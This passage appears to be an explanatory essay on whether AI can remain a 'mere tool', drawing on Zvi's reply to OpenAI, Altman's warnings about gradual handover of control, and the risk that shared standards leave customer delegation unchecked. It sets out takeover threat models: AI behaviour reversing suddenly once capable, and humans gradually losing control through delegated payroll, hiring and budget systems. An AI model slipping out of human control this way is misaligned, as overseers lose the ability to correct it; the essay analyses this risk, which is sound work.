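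The blogger Zvi doubts that AI can remain a "mere tool" indefinitely, with people giving directions and AI following them. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to an earlier document, identifies this as the company's central assumption. He expects that many current trends in how AI behaves would reverse, perhaps suddenly, once AI became capable enough. A defender of OpenAI can reply that the November proposal is meant to address this case, because developers would have to stop at a threshold if they could not show that people were still in control, but this safeguard depends on how good the tests at the threshold are.

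People could also lose control gradually. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman and Brockman strongly oppose a gradual handover of control to AI, and Altman thinks that preventing one means reckoning with competitive pressure and with both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. For example, a company could let one system run its payroll, then another its hiring, then a third its budget, with managers setting each system's aim and each system doing its job well. If, after ten years, nobody at the company remembered how to do the work or could judge whether to take it back, the managers would have lost control even though no system had ever chosen its own aims.

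"People" can also mean two things in these promises. In an interview on August 23, Altman said "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he worried that a handful of companies would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. *Our principles* is mostly about that danger too, while the November statement is about people losing control to machines. Giving everyone a personal AGI would help with the first danger but might make the second worse, because a billion people could each direct their own system without anyone controlling the combined effect.

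If Gwern is right that AI agents outcompete AI tools, companies may hand over their planning even when they would prefer to keep people in charge. OpenAI's answer to competitive pressure is shared standards, so that careful developers don't fall behind. But the standards it proposed in November would apply to AI developers and would not limit how much of their own planning customers may hand over to a model that has passed every threshold.
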